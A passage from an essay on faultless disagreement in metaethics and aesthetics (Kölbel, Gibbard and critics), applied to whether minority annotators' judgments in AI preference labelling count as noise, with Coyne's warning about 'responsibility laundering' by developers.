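Expressivists might reply that judgments of beauty are neither true nor false. Kölbel answers that the argument can be made without the word "true", using the principle that if Kelly wasn't prettier, it is a mistake to think that she was. Expressivists like Blackburn, who want value judgments to be able to contradict each other, would find that principle hard to reject.

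Another reply is that Bob and Paul are each describing their own preferences. Both would then be right, but they wouldn't be disagreeing. Kölbel objects to this with an example. Suppose somebody believes on Monday that Matisse is better than Picasso, and changes their mind by Wednesday after looking at more paintings. They will now say that Monday's belief was false. But it is still true that they preferred Matisse on Monday, so believing that Matisse is better can't be the same as believing that they prefer him.

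Kölbel's own solution makes truth relative to a person's perspective, so believing something is a mistake only if it is untrue from the believer's perspective. The rules of thinking and speaking require everyone to agree on some questions, such as how many chairs are in a room, but not on others, such as whether sardines are tasty.

Several philosophers think that we can keep faultless disagreement without going so far. Schafer (2011), in *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism*, argues that faultless disagreement about taste is compatible with an ordinary realist account of what the sentences mean. *Faultless Moral Disagreement* defends a similar position for morality, as long as "faultless" describes how people form their beliefs. Hu (2020), in *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement*, holds that in some of these cases one person's belief is false even though both people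 followed the rules for forming beliefs. We often make this distinction in ordinary life. In an example from Kurth's *Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes*, a plan can make sense because it came from a trusted adviser, and still be wrong because the adviser was a bad one.

Kölbel finds views of this kind puzzling, because they imply that someone could have all the relevant evidence, reason perfectly and still reach a false conclusion about who is prettier. Relativism has a problem too. According to *Disagreement relativism and doxastic revision*, the disagreements that relativists call faultless never give either side a reason to reconsider, although we normally expect disagreement to give such a reason at least sometimes.

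Neither Kölbel's view nor his critics' gives much support to the reading of disagreement as noise. If a disagreement about the length of an answer is faultless in Kölbel's sense, the 30 people in the minority have made no mistake, and learning that 70 others disagree gives them no reason to reconsider. If his critics are right, somebody may believe something false, but the four-step argument doesn't show who. It applies equally to Bob and Paul, and would still do so if 70 people agreed with Bob and 30 with Paul.

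### One system, one policy

Defenders of the noise reading can fairly say that lasting disagreement doesn't refute realism. Gibbard imagines a man, Wilberforce, who understands all the evidence for evolution but finds it more plausible that a deceiving spirit made the world six thousand years ago, fossils included. Nobody can catch him in a contradiction, but the age of the Earth doesn't depend on what he finds plausible. Similarly, 30 people's refusal to change their minds doesn't prove that a question has no right answer.

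People often make judgments that are wrong by their own standards, as the VARIERR annotators did, so some apparent conflicts of value would probably disappear if everyone read more carefully. But people in the majority misread too, and correcting their mistakes might make the majority smaller.

Their most practical argument is that one system may need one policy. If someone asks a chatbot who won the 2020 US election, it can answer or decline, but it can't do both. People may never agree on which it should do, so the developer needs a way to turn their conflicting views into a decision, and a single score for each response provides one.

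The need for a single policy is a good reason to choose a rule for combining people's judgments, but not to describe the people who lose under that rule as noise. Every country has to decide which side of the road to drive on, and people who would have preferred the other side haven't misperceived the correct one. The need for a decision also doesn't determine which rule to use. A majority vote, the average strength of preference and a veto for the people most affected would each produce one policy, but could all produce different ones. Someone who chooses between them has to argue about fairness or welfare, and calling the losers noise avoids that argument by assuming that they had nothing at stake.

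The description also affects what developers do next. If the 30 dissenters are a source of random error, developers can reasonably collect more labels until the errors average out, or replace the dissenters with annotators who agree more often. If the dissenters have a stake in the result, replacing them is more like removing voters from the electoral roll. Coyne says it makes little sense to treat annotators as legitimate stakeholders and then drop them for disagreeing with each other or with the designers.

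Coyne also warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company says that independent annotators or the public decided how its system should behave, while keeping much of the control. Coyne thinks developers are entitled to make choices about style, such as preferring short answers. A company with that preference could say so, and an annotator who preferred long answers would then know whose preference had prevailed.
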